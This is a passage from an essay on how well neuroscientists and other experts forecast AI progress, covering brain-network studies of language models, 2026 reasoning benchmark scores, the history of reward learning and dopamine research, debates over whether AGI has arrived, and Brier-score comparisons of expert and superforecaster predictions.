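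This fits Kanwisher's description of the models as language processors. But the models that did best in 2021 were of GPT-2's generation and could hardly reason, so the result is little evidence of what later models contain. A close match with one brain network also can't show that a model has learned nothing else. Mahowald and colleagues mention that models learn patterns no speaker needs, such as where a line of text will break.

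*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looked for the brain's division of labour inside the models. It identified a circuit for each of ten tasks, meaning the smallest part of the network that could do the task nearly as well as the whole. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional ones, as Mahowald and colleagues might have hoped. However, circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no clear counterpart to the brain's single language network. Circuits for formal tasks could still often stand in for one another, which hints that they share some mechanism. The models may have developed some of the brain's modularity without being designed to.

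### Scores on reasoning tests

If language models were only language processors, they should do badly on problems that people solve without the language network. Two especially useful tests of this are ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, published the latest scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and QbitAI reported the mathematics results in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

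| Test | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Best leading model at the test's release |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
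| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | Original 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected set of 43 problems |

A harness is the program that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. The two September scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point difference is due to the harness. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's input over a long game. ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. The rest of the improvement fits the label "met by an added component".

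The two mathematics scores are not strictly comparable either, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of the whole FrontierMath set. But the corrections cannot explain a rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent.

These results contradict the claim that such systems can only process language, at least if thinking includes solving hard mathematical problems and working out the rules of a new game. A defender could reply that the leading models are no longer pure models of language, since developers also train them on images and by reinforcement learning. Kanwisher could make this reply, having spoken in March 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. It would be harder for Riley to make, because he was writing more than a year after those models appeared, about the systems that companies were then spending their money on.

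Riley's remark about being trapped in our vocabulary can't be tested as stated, because he did not say what a machine would have to produce to show that it had escaped. People, too, express new ideas mostly in words they already had.

### What reinforcement learning added

The moderate version has done better, because the large gains in reasoning came after developers added reinforcement learning to word prediction. In a common version of the method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each attempt, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt *i* then gets a weight

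*Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄*

where *rᵢ* is its score and *r̄* is the average score for that problem. Training makes attempts with a positive weight more likely and attempts with a negative weight less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Nobody tells the model how to reason. It keeps whatever habits tend to lead to right answers.

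The improvement from older models to o1 on PlanBench's disguised problems is what one would expect if predicting text is not enough for functional competence. But o1 may have differed from the older models in other ways that contributed to the improvement, and companies rarely publish tests that change only one stage of training.

The formula also shows how much reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. If all eight attempts are wrong, the average and every weight are 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces occasionally, and the model must have learned that reasoning from text. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taken a weak ability that word prediction had already created and made it reliable. Mahowald and colleagues could accept this, since they expected text to teach a good deal, but someone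 who thinks that text teaches only language would have trouble explaining the first right answers.

Their other suggestion, that successful models would need separate mechanisms for language and thought, has less support. As with planning, reinforcement learning improved the existing network without adding a reasoning module. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the network work on each token, and Mahowald and colleagues count this as a step towards modularity. But Musser explains that its main advantage is making a large network cheaper to train and run. Developers do not assign grammar to one expert and logic to another. The circuit study leaves open the possibility that training separates language and thought by itself. That would partly confirm the prediction, but modularity would then be a result of good training rather than something engineers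 need to design.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

In early 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* commentary that today's language models already have general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning and Leon Bergen is a linguist, so none of them is mainly a neuroscientist.

They define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of ability, with human beings as the standard. They think a machine need not be perfect or know every field to qualify, because a person need not. According to Johnson, who described the commentary for the university, they weigh three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 study people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time in a Turing test. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results at olympiads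 and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They hold that the best models have reached the first two.

Several objections concern the definition. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the definition the commentary starts from, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. In the comments, Daniel Story points out that the commentary later dismisses bodily skills as an unfair, human-centred demand, although its own standard was human. Another commenter, Will Conner, thinks general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. The commentary's answer is that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent if it gave accurate replies whenever asked, even if it never started anything itself. That is reasonable for intelligence in a broad sense but less convincing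 for the full range of what people do, because deciding what to work on is a large part of many jobs.

Other critics deny that performance can settle the question. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also in the comments, uses the old example of a giant look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. It would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts just 100 tokens long, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this and says his point is conceptual. He is probably right that the word "intelligence" normally implies something about how a system gets its answers. But a forecast that machines will fail at human tasks is only about the answers, so the table would refute it.

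In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people know language models work by statistically predicting tokens, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. He would accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does. This standard is too strict, because no machine that follows its own design could meet it. It would also disqualify people if we had a complete account of their neurons. Knowing how a model was trained also does not explain how it solves a particular problem, and Bergen stresses that researchers still lack a detailed account of that.

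In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) prefers to say that a model behaves as if it knew the law, because engineers built it to produce the signs of thought. He makes an exception for programming, where code either runs or doesn't, and this seems to cover mathematics with checkable answers too.

Marcus and two colleagues, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, raise the objection that evidence could settle. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, they argue that the commentary mistakes high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world. The scores from September 2026 are much higher than those available to the four academics, but they still come from well-defined tasks, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.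 Marcus's objection would be much weaker if models could take over unfamiliar, loosely defined jobs. METR's finding that models do badly at designing useful tests suggests that they cannot yet do this reliably.

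## Neuroscientists who expected artificial networks to succeed

Neuroscientists were always divided over whether artificial networks would fall short. Some of those with the highest hopes for these networks came from brain research, and they often cited the brain as a reason for their confidence. Zador told Middlebrooks that when he started graduate school in the late 1980s, computational neuroscience and artificial neural networks were really one field. Its members hoped to learn how brain circuits compute and use that knowledge to build better machines. "AI" then meant programs that manipulate symbols, which many of them considered the opposite of what they were doing.

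### Sejnowski's existence proof

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, worked on artificial neural networks from the field's early days. In 1987 he and Charles Rosenberg published NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. It took in seven letters at a time and produced a sound for the middle one. It had fewer than 20,000 weights and no built-in pronunciation rules. It produced the right sound about 95 per cent of the time on its training text and 78 per cent of the time on a new passage.

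Sejnowski was optimistic because evolution had already produced networks of cells that could see and speak, while the symbolic programs of the time had no such precedent. This is a good reason to think that some kind of network can be intelligent, but it doesn't show when one would be built or whether a network of point neurons trained by backpropagation is the right kind. Sejnowski later acknowledged that in the 1980s nobody knew how well the learning methods would work in much larger networks. Finding out required faster computers and more data.

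He also hedged in a 2020 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, writing that deep learning had been inspired by the cerebral cortex and that other brain regions might hold lessons about autonomy and general intelligence. He expected both to require major breakthroughs. Developers have since made language models much better at planning without copying those regions. But they did so partly through reinforcement learning, and one of the regions he had in mind, the basal ganglia, is central to how animals learn from reward.

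Like Crick, Sejnowski distinguishes studying brains from building machines. In a conversation published by AIhub, he said that people misunderstand how artificial networks relate to biological ones, because there are two different goals.

### Dopamine and reward-prediction error

Research on dopamine is the best example of brain research encouraging AI researchers. In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, the neurons fired less at the moment it was due.

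This is what temporal-difference learning would produce. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, had developed this form of reinforcement learning in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward will follow from each situation, and corrects it by the reward-prediction error:

*δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)*

Here *r* is the reward received at that moment and *γ* sets how much later rewards count. With *γ* = 1 and juice worth 1, the formula reproduces all of Schultz's observations:

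| Moment | *r* | *V*(next) | *V*(now) | *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before any learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light comes on, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected juice does not arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

P. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Sejnowski proposed in 1996 that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague made the case famous a year later. Dayan later directed the Gatsby Unit, a centre for computational neuroscience at University College London. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met there, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

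Hassabis and three DeepMind colleagues wrote in a 2017 review that neuroscience can both suggest new algorithms and support ones that engineers already have. If brains turn out to use a method, it is more likely to be a useful part of a general intelligence, and a company has more reason to persist with it when early results are poor. DeepMind persisted with reinforcement learning throughout its work on Atari games, Go and chess.

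The inference has limits. Sutton had drawn on theories of animal conditioning, so his algorithm and the brain research it matched were not independent lines of work. Animals that learn through dopamine also start with working senses and innate preferences, so their learning provides little evidence of how far reward could take a network that starts from random weights. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at their games without becoming generally capable. Broad ability came from pretraining on text, and reinforcement learning later made the resulting models much better at reasoning. Those who had bet on reward were right that it would matter, but they overestimated how much it would contribute.

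Ideas have also travelled from AI to neuroscience. AI researchers found that agents learned better if they predicted the whole range of possible rewards, not just the average. In 2020 a team from DeepMind and Harvard reported signs of the same kind of prediction in mice, whose dopamine neurons differed in how much reward they predicted.

### Legg's forecast of 2028

Legg made the clearest early forecast, which he explained on his blog at the end of 2009. His doctorate was on the theory of machine intelligence, not neuroscience, but he was working at the Gatsby Unit at the time. He thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive around 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. His average estimate was 2028, because he gave some weight to much later dates.

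In a 2011 interview he estimated when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, giving a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. That is a narrower standard than AGI as most people define it. In 2023 he still put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about half.

Legg originally based his prediction of 2025 on the exponential growth of computing power, an argument he had encountered in the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He wrote in 2009 that he had been predicting that date for ten years, so he had settled on it well before he worked among neuroscientists. What he learned at Gatsby made him more confident that the date was realistic. He thought the brain looked like a sensible design for a general intelligence, with a reinforcement-learning system that researchers already understood fairly well.

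He was less impressed by what they knew about the cortex. He doubted that research on it would help AI much for at least five years, and guessed that machine learning would produce something to fill the cortex's role within about ten. That was a good guess, since large pretrained networks arrived roughly when he expected and drew little on cortical anatomy. Most of the methods he listed as candidates, such as deep belief networks, were not the ones that succeeded.

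The 2028 forecast itself is still open, but Legg made it three years before AlexNet, when few researchers expected much from neural networks.

Most neuroscientists did not reason from exponential trends, even about their own field. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) revisited a 2014 collection of essays on the future of neuroscience, many by the people who planned the field's large projects. One of his conclusions was "We are very bad at predicting exponential technology".

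### Hassabis's breakthroughs

Hassabis's views on AI were more clearly based on neuroscience than Legg's. For his doctorate he studied people with damage to the hippocampus, and in 2007 he and his colleagues reported that these patients had trouble imagining new scenes as well as remembering old ones. In a 2010 talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, he recommended that AI researchers use neuroscience to learn which functions the brain has and what algorithms it uses, and engineer the rest. He presented this as a middle course between copying the brain cell by cell and ignoring it. He has since said that DeepMind's founders thought of AGI as a twenty-year project, which would put its completion around 2030.

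Hassabis was optimistic, but he also listed what was missing. In 2016 he, Kumaran and McClelland wrote that intelligent agents must have two learning systems. In the 2017 review, he and his colleagues called for a better grasp of physics, learning from fewer examples, transfer of knowledge between tasks, and planning by imagination. The critics named much the same gaps, but Hassabis expected engineers to fill them.

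Hassabis still had a list of missing capabilities in 2026. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". He named learning from a few examples, continual learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He gave AGI a 50 per cent chance within the decade, and elsewhere put it five to ten years away. If "within the decade" means by 2030, the first estimate is slightly more optimistic than the second.

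Hassabis also sets a high standard for AGI. He requires every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, so a system would have to come up with important conjectures as well as prove them. The San Diego academics who declared in early 2026 that AGI had arrived did not require revolutionary discovery, which partly explains why they and Hassabis disagree.

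Some of the four gaps he identified have held up better than others. The best models' results in planning and mathematics have weakened his point about reasoning, at least for problems with checkable answers. Continual learning is still a gap, and files and long contexts only partly make up for the lack of long-term memory.

The optimists were right that neural networks would succeed. Their main mistake, even among the well informed, was about which networks would succeed and how they would learn. The 2017 review appeared within weeks of the paper that introduced the transformer, but nothing in its agenda suggested that the next large advance would come from predicting text on an enormous scale. DeepMind had expected to reach general ability through agents that learn in simulated worlds.

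### What AI borrowed

Reviews of the two fields usually give neuroscience a lot of credit. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) starts with the McCulloch-Pitts neuron, then traces the influence of Hebbian learning on Hopfield networks, which store memories as stable patterns. It describes Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early trainable classifier, as a translation of these biological insights. Most of these ideas borrowed from neuroscience date from the 1940s and 1950s.

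Neuroscience's influence on later systems is harder to judge. *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026) points out that the label "brain-inspired" is too vague to help, because the brain's parts do very different things. A design inspired by the hippocampus has little in common with one inspired by the first stage of visual processing. It is more useful to ask how closely engineers followed the biology in each case, and whether today's language models would work without the borrowed idea.

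Convolution has the best-documented link to the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the scene, and Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network on that plan in 1980. But a convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere in an image. The regions that Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded to were often lopsided and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, so the cells were not copies of one another. Repeating one filter was an engineering simplification that greatly reduced the number of weights. Language models do not need convolution, and many leading vision models now use transformers instead.

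Reinforcement learning matters far more to current systems. It draws mainly on the psychology of animal learning and control engineering, since Sutton's algorithm came before the dopamine findings that seemed to confirm it.

Replay is weaker evidence of neuroscience's influence on AI than it looks. Kumaran credited the theory of two learning systems with inspiring parts of DeepMind's Atari network, but the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton published their recordings of replay in sleeping rats. Neuroscience may still have encouraged DeepMind to use the method.

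The transformer's design draws least on the brain. Its designers wanted a translation system that could process all the words of a sentence in parallel, which suits graphics chips. Zador called transformers "almost a counterexample" to the successes of NeuroAI. Developers likewise learned the value of scale by training larger and larger models and measuring the results. Neuroscience therefore contributed the basic unit of language models and, less directly, their training by reward, but little else that is specific.

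### The dispute over citations

In October 2026 Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, tried to measure the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and AI by looking at how papers in each field cite the other. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he concluded that the connection is real and growing but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. He wrote that recent achievements in AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles", though he still considers the human brain the only known system with fully general intelligence.

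The Transmitter published two commentaries on the analysis. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI. This is plausible, because researchers stop citing ideas that have become common knowledge. A team that trains a language model by reinforcement learning will cite recent work on the method but probably not the animal experiments behind it. Citations can also exaggerate influence, since a paper may mention the brain in its introduction without using any ideas from neuroscience.

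The other commentary stresses the rising number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience and calls it a substantial footprint. In a field growing as fast as AI, such papers can become more numerous while their share of all AI papers falls. If, to use invented figures, they rose from 1,000 to 3,000 a year while all AI papers rose from 20,000 to 200,000, their number would triple but their share would fall from 5 to 1.5 per cent. The research community would be healthy, but most of AI would be developing without it. Neither figure measures the importance of the few borrowed ideas, which depends on how a system performs without them.

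### Lessons that engineers have not used

Neuroscientists can be optimistic about artificial networks and still think there is more to learn from brains. Sejnowski, David Sussillo and Adam Marblestone co-authored *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the paper that proposed the embodied Turing test.

Sussillo is a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain, Meta Reality Labs and Stanford. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), he discussed how neuroscience and AI have grown apart. According to the article, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI" in the long term. This mild claim has no date, so slow progress could not refute it.

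Marblestone, who worked at DeepMind and now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, is more specific about what the secrets might be. In a 2016 paper, he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain, like an artificial network, learns by reducing some measure of error or cost. They suggested that the brain, unlike most networks, uses many such measures, which differ between regions and change as a child develops, and that much of the brain's evolution went into shaping these training signals.

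The paper gives the example of how babies learn to recognise hands. A hand is hard to define by its appearance, but a simple innate detector could pick out events in which one moving thing sets another in motion. Hands cause most of these events in a baby's view, so the detector would supply labelled examples from which a general learning system could learn what hands look like. The genome would need to specify only the detector, which fits within Zador's genomic bottleneck. According to Middlebrooks, Zador is also interested in the related question of how animals coordinate numerous objectives at once.

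Language models, by contrast, learn most of what they know from one objective, predicting the next token. Marblestone's proposal could explain why children need so much less data, though developers may be able to make up for the missing objectives with more data, as with innate wiring. A direct test would train two networks of the same design on the recordings of what a baby sees and hears, one with a single objective and the other with a developmental sequence of them. It would then compare how much data each needs before it recognises hands, faces and words.

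## Whether neuroscientists forecast AI better than others

Neuroscientists disagreed about whether artificial networks would succeed. Sejnowski and Hassabis expected them to, while Edelman and Zador had serious doubts. By October 2026, fourteen of the best-known predictions from either side, including one by Legg, who worked among neuroscientists, had fared as follows.

| Who | When | Prediction | Outcome |
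|---|---|---|---|
| Reeke and Edelman | 1988 | Training will not give networks common sense | Contradicted, as far as written tests can show |
| Reeke and Edelman | 1988 | AI will come only from hardware that works by selection, not from ordinary computers | Still standing |
| Hawkins | 2004 | Machines will become intelligent through the principles of the cortex, not through more computing power | Not testable as stated |
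| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI will arrive between 2018 and 2036 (90 per cent), with an average estimate of 2028 | Still standing |
| Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland | 2016 | Intelligent agents must have a fast and a slow learning system | Partly met by an added component |
| Zador | 2019 | Only a machine structured like a brain can do what people do | Still standing |
| Zador | 2019 | Scaling is unlikely to produce machines that build nests, stalk prey or load dishwashers | Contradicted for dishwashers, if Figure's account of its robot is accurate; otherwise still standing |
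| Zador | Until late 2022 | No language model will be any good without grounding | Contradicted |
| Zador and colleagues | 2022 | Machines will master animal skills first and human reasoning afterwards | Contradicted |
| Momennejad and colleagues | 2023 | Language models need a hippocampus and a prefrontal cortex | Contradicted for puzzles that a text fully describes; met by an added component for longer work |
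| Pezzulo, Friston and colleagues | 2023 | Genuine understanding requires learning through action | Not testable as stated |
| Kanwisher | 2024 | Nobody should expect language models to think | Contradicted |
| Kadambi, Damasio and colleagues | 2025 | Human-level generalisation requires a lasting model of one's own internal states | Still standing |
| Hassabis | 2026 | AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the decade | Still standing |

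The contradicted claims are mostly about abilities that a machine can show in writing, such as common sense and reasoning. Three of the sceptical claims that have not been contradicted are about what general intelligence requires: selective hardware, a brain-like structure or a model of internal states. No machine can be a counterexample to these three until researchers agree that it has general intelligence, so the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence for them.

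### Why famous claims are a biased sample

The outcomes in the table would not show how well neuroscientists forecast, because the claims are not a random sample. People repeat bold claims, and a neuroscientist who is unsure whether networks can reach general intelligence has little reason to write an essay about it. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 neuroscientists expect networks to stall and 20 of them publish that view, while only 9 of the other 900 publish anything. Then 69 per cent of the published opinions (20 of 29) are sceptical, although only 10 per cent of the neuroscientists are.

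Hindsight adds to the bias. Zador's view about grounding is easy to find because he admitted his mistake in an interview, but nobody knows how many researchers thought the same in 2022 and never said so. The claims are also not independent, since Zador made three alone and co-wrote a fourth. The critics would do much better in a table limited to robots and much worse in one limited to language.

### Why "cannot" is hard to score

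An undated claim that machines cannot do something can be disproved but never confirmed, because a machine might still do it later. An optimist's claim that machines will do it "eventually" has the opposite problem. Vague probabilities are also a problem. When Zador wrote that scaling did not appear likely to give machines the skills of animals, he could have meant a 5 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance.

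Other sceptical statements describe the AI of their time, but readers treat them as forecasts. Scientific American's *AI's Big Challenge*, published after a US executive order on AI, found "no convincing demonstration of anything remotely approaching" intelligence in the technology of the time. That could have been true without implying anything about the machines of 2026.

Forecasting researchers avoid these problems by asking for the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date. They can then calculate a Brier score:

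*B = (p − o)²*

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 5 per cent scores (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by giving the probability they believe. If an event has a 20 per cent chance, a forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.16 on average, compared with 0.18 for a forecast of 5 per cent and 0.25 for one of 50 per cent. Bad luck can still affect the score on a single question, so researchers average over many.

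Among the neuroscientists and their close colleagues, only Legg and Hassabis gave forecasts that this formula can score. In 2011 Legg gave AI a 10 per cent chance of matching people at science and programming by 2018. It didn't, so his penalty is 0.01. He also gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2028, and Hassabis gave AGI a 50 per cent chance within the decade. Both of those forecasts will get a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Legg's 2009 forecast of a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2036 is more revealing, because its penalty will be 0.01 if the AI arrives by then and 0.81 if it doesn't, provided that people can agree on what counts as human-level.

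None of the sceptical claims in the table came with a probability. Zador's dishwasher prediction is the easiest to score. If "not likely" meant 10 per cent by 2026, and Figure's demonstration counts, the forecast has a squared error of 0.81. If it meant 40 per cent, the error is 0.36. Zador's score therefore depends heavily on how the reader interprets "not likely".

### No survey of neuroscientists

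No published survey seems to have asked neuroscientists as a group when AGI will arrive or whether present methods can reach it, so there are only scattered individual answers. For example, in Imagining the Digital Future's *The impacts of narrow AI will be mostly beneficial*, a self-described expert in neuroscience and neural networks expects self-improving AGI in three to 15 years. One person's forecast doesn't show what the profession thinks.

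A direct comparison between neuroscientists and other experts is therefore impossible, but we can still check whether other experts made the same kind of mistake.

### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Its questions were nearly identical to those of surveys in 2016 and 2022, so the answers can be compared. In 2022 the combined forecast gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. This 13-year shift suggests that recent progress had surprised many researchers.

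The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the year of the survey. When the survey asked in 2023 about the full automation of all occupations, the 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, and the gap is a reason not to treat either as precise.

AAAI (2025), an association of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and about a fifth were students. On one question, 76 per cent said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports this as 76 per cent of all 475. But respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55 per cent chose reasoning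 and 31 per cent embodiment, so the 76 per cent may be a share of fewer than 475 people.

The 24 AI researchers on the panel behind the report had much the same worries as the neuroscientists. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses they identified, including long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory and interaction with the real world. Of the survey respondents who answered the questions on embodiment, 75 per cent thought it important for the future of AI research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the report, told Live Science that the basic problem was reliance on large feedforward circuits, in which signals travel only one way. Hawkins had made a similar complaint in 2004.

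Later events also count against some of these doubts. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought that symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit symbols by rules, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning required. A language model without tools later matched a prize-winning symbolic planner in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, though planning puzzles are only one kind of reasoning. Live Science also reports that some respondents saw the absence of GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released it later that year. The main finding, about scaling, is as hard to judge as Zador's 2019 remark, because people disagree about which later methods count as scaling up current approaches.

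### Forecasts with scores

The best evidence on accuracy comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 169 experts in relevant fields and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer.

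The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the progress AI actually made.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
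| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each figure counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. But all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent tests.

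The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected fast progress in general. The same tendency made their forecasts worse on climate technology. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

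Underestimation continued after 2022. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, lower than the 50 per cent that the median date alone would suggest.

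The panel also forecast METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covered an earlier survey of the same panel, had already said that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

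### Whether neuroscientists erred more

AI researchers and professional forecasters therefore made the same kind of mistake as the neuroscientists who doubted language models. Without a survey of neuroscientists, the evidence cannot show whether they did better or worse. The visible difference is in how the groups expressed their doubts. The tournament's experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of an Olympiad gold medal, which produced a squared error of 0.84. A critic who said it could not happen, and meant a probability of zero, would have scored 1. The scores are close because 8.6 per cent was already a confident forecast that AI would not win gold.

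People outside neuroscience also make claims that nobody can score. R&D World quotes Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, as saying in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. He was estimating progress, not probability, and gave no way to test the estimate. Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming. Many users did complain about it, but its 50 per cent time horizon, as measured by METR, was more than four times as long as o1's, and "underwhelming" is too vague to settle whether he was right.

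### Tetlock on expertise

Expertise in a subject does not guarantee good forecasts about it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported on tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics, collected from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than random guessing and worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own areas than well-informed outsiders. Tetlock's "hedgehogs", who explained most things through one big idea, did worse than his "foxes", who drew on many. Experts whom the media often consulted tended to be less accurate than obscure ones.

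Several well-known critics of AI fit Tetlock's description of a hedgehog, an expert who reasons from one big idea. Edelman reasoned from selection, Friston from free energy and Damasio from homeostasis. But Legg's forecast, which has held up well so far, also came largely from one idea, the exponential growth of computing power. Tetlock's results are a reason to be cautious about famous experts, but he did not study forecasts about technology, so they cannot show who was right about AI.

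His later work showed that some people do forecast consistently well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper he co-wrote, cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of questions about world politics. Yet they did worse than domain experts on the AI questions of 2022. Forecasters who do well on most questions have usually learned to expect slow change, which makes their forecasts worse when a technology improves fast. Knowing the field seems to have helped the experts in this case.

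Expertise in brains is different from expertise in AI. Foreseeing GPT-4 required knowing how much text and computing power developers would use, and what a transformer would learn from them. Neuroscientists don't learn either of these from studying brains. They do learn which functions an intelligent animal has, but this is more useful for suggesting what a machine lacks than for predicting when somebody will supply it.

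### BrainBench

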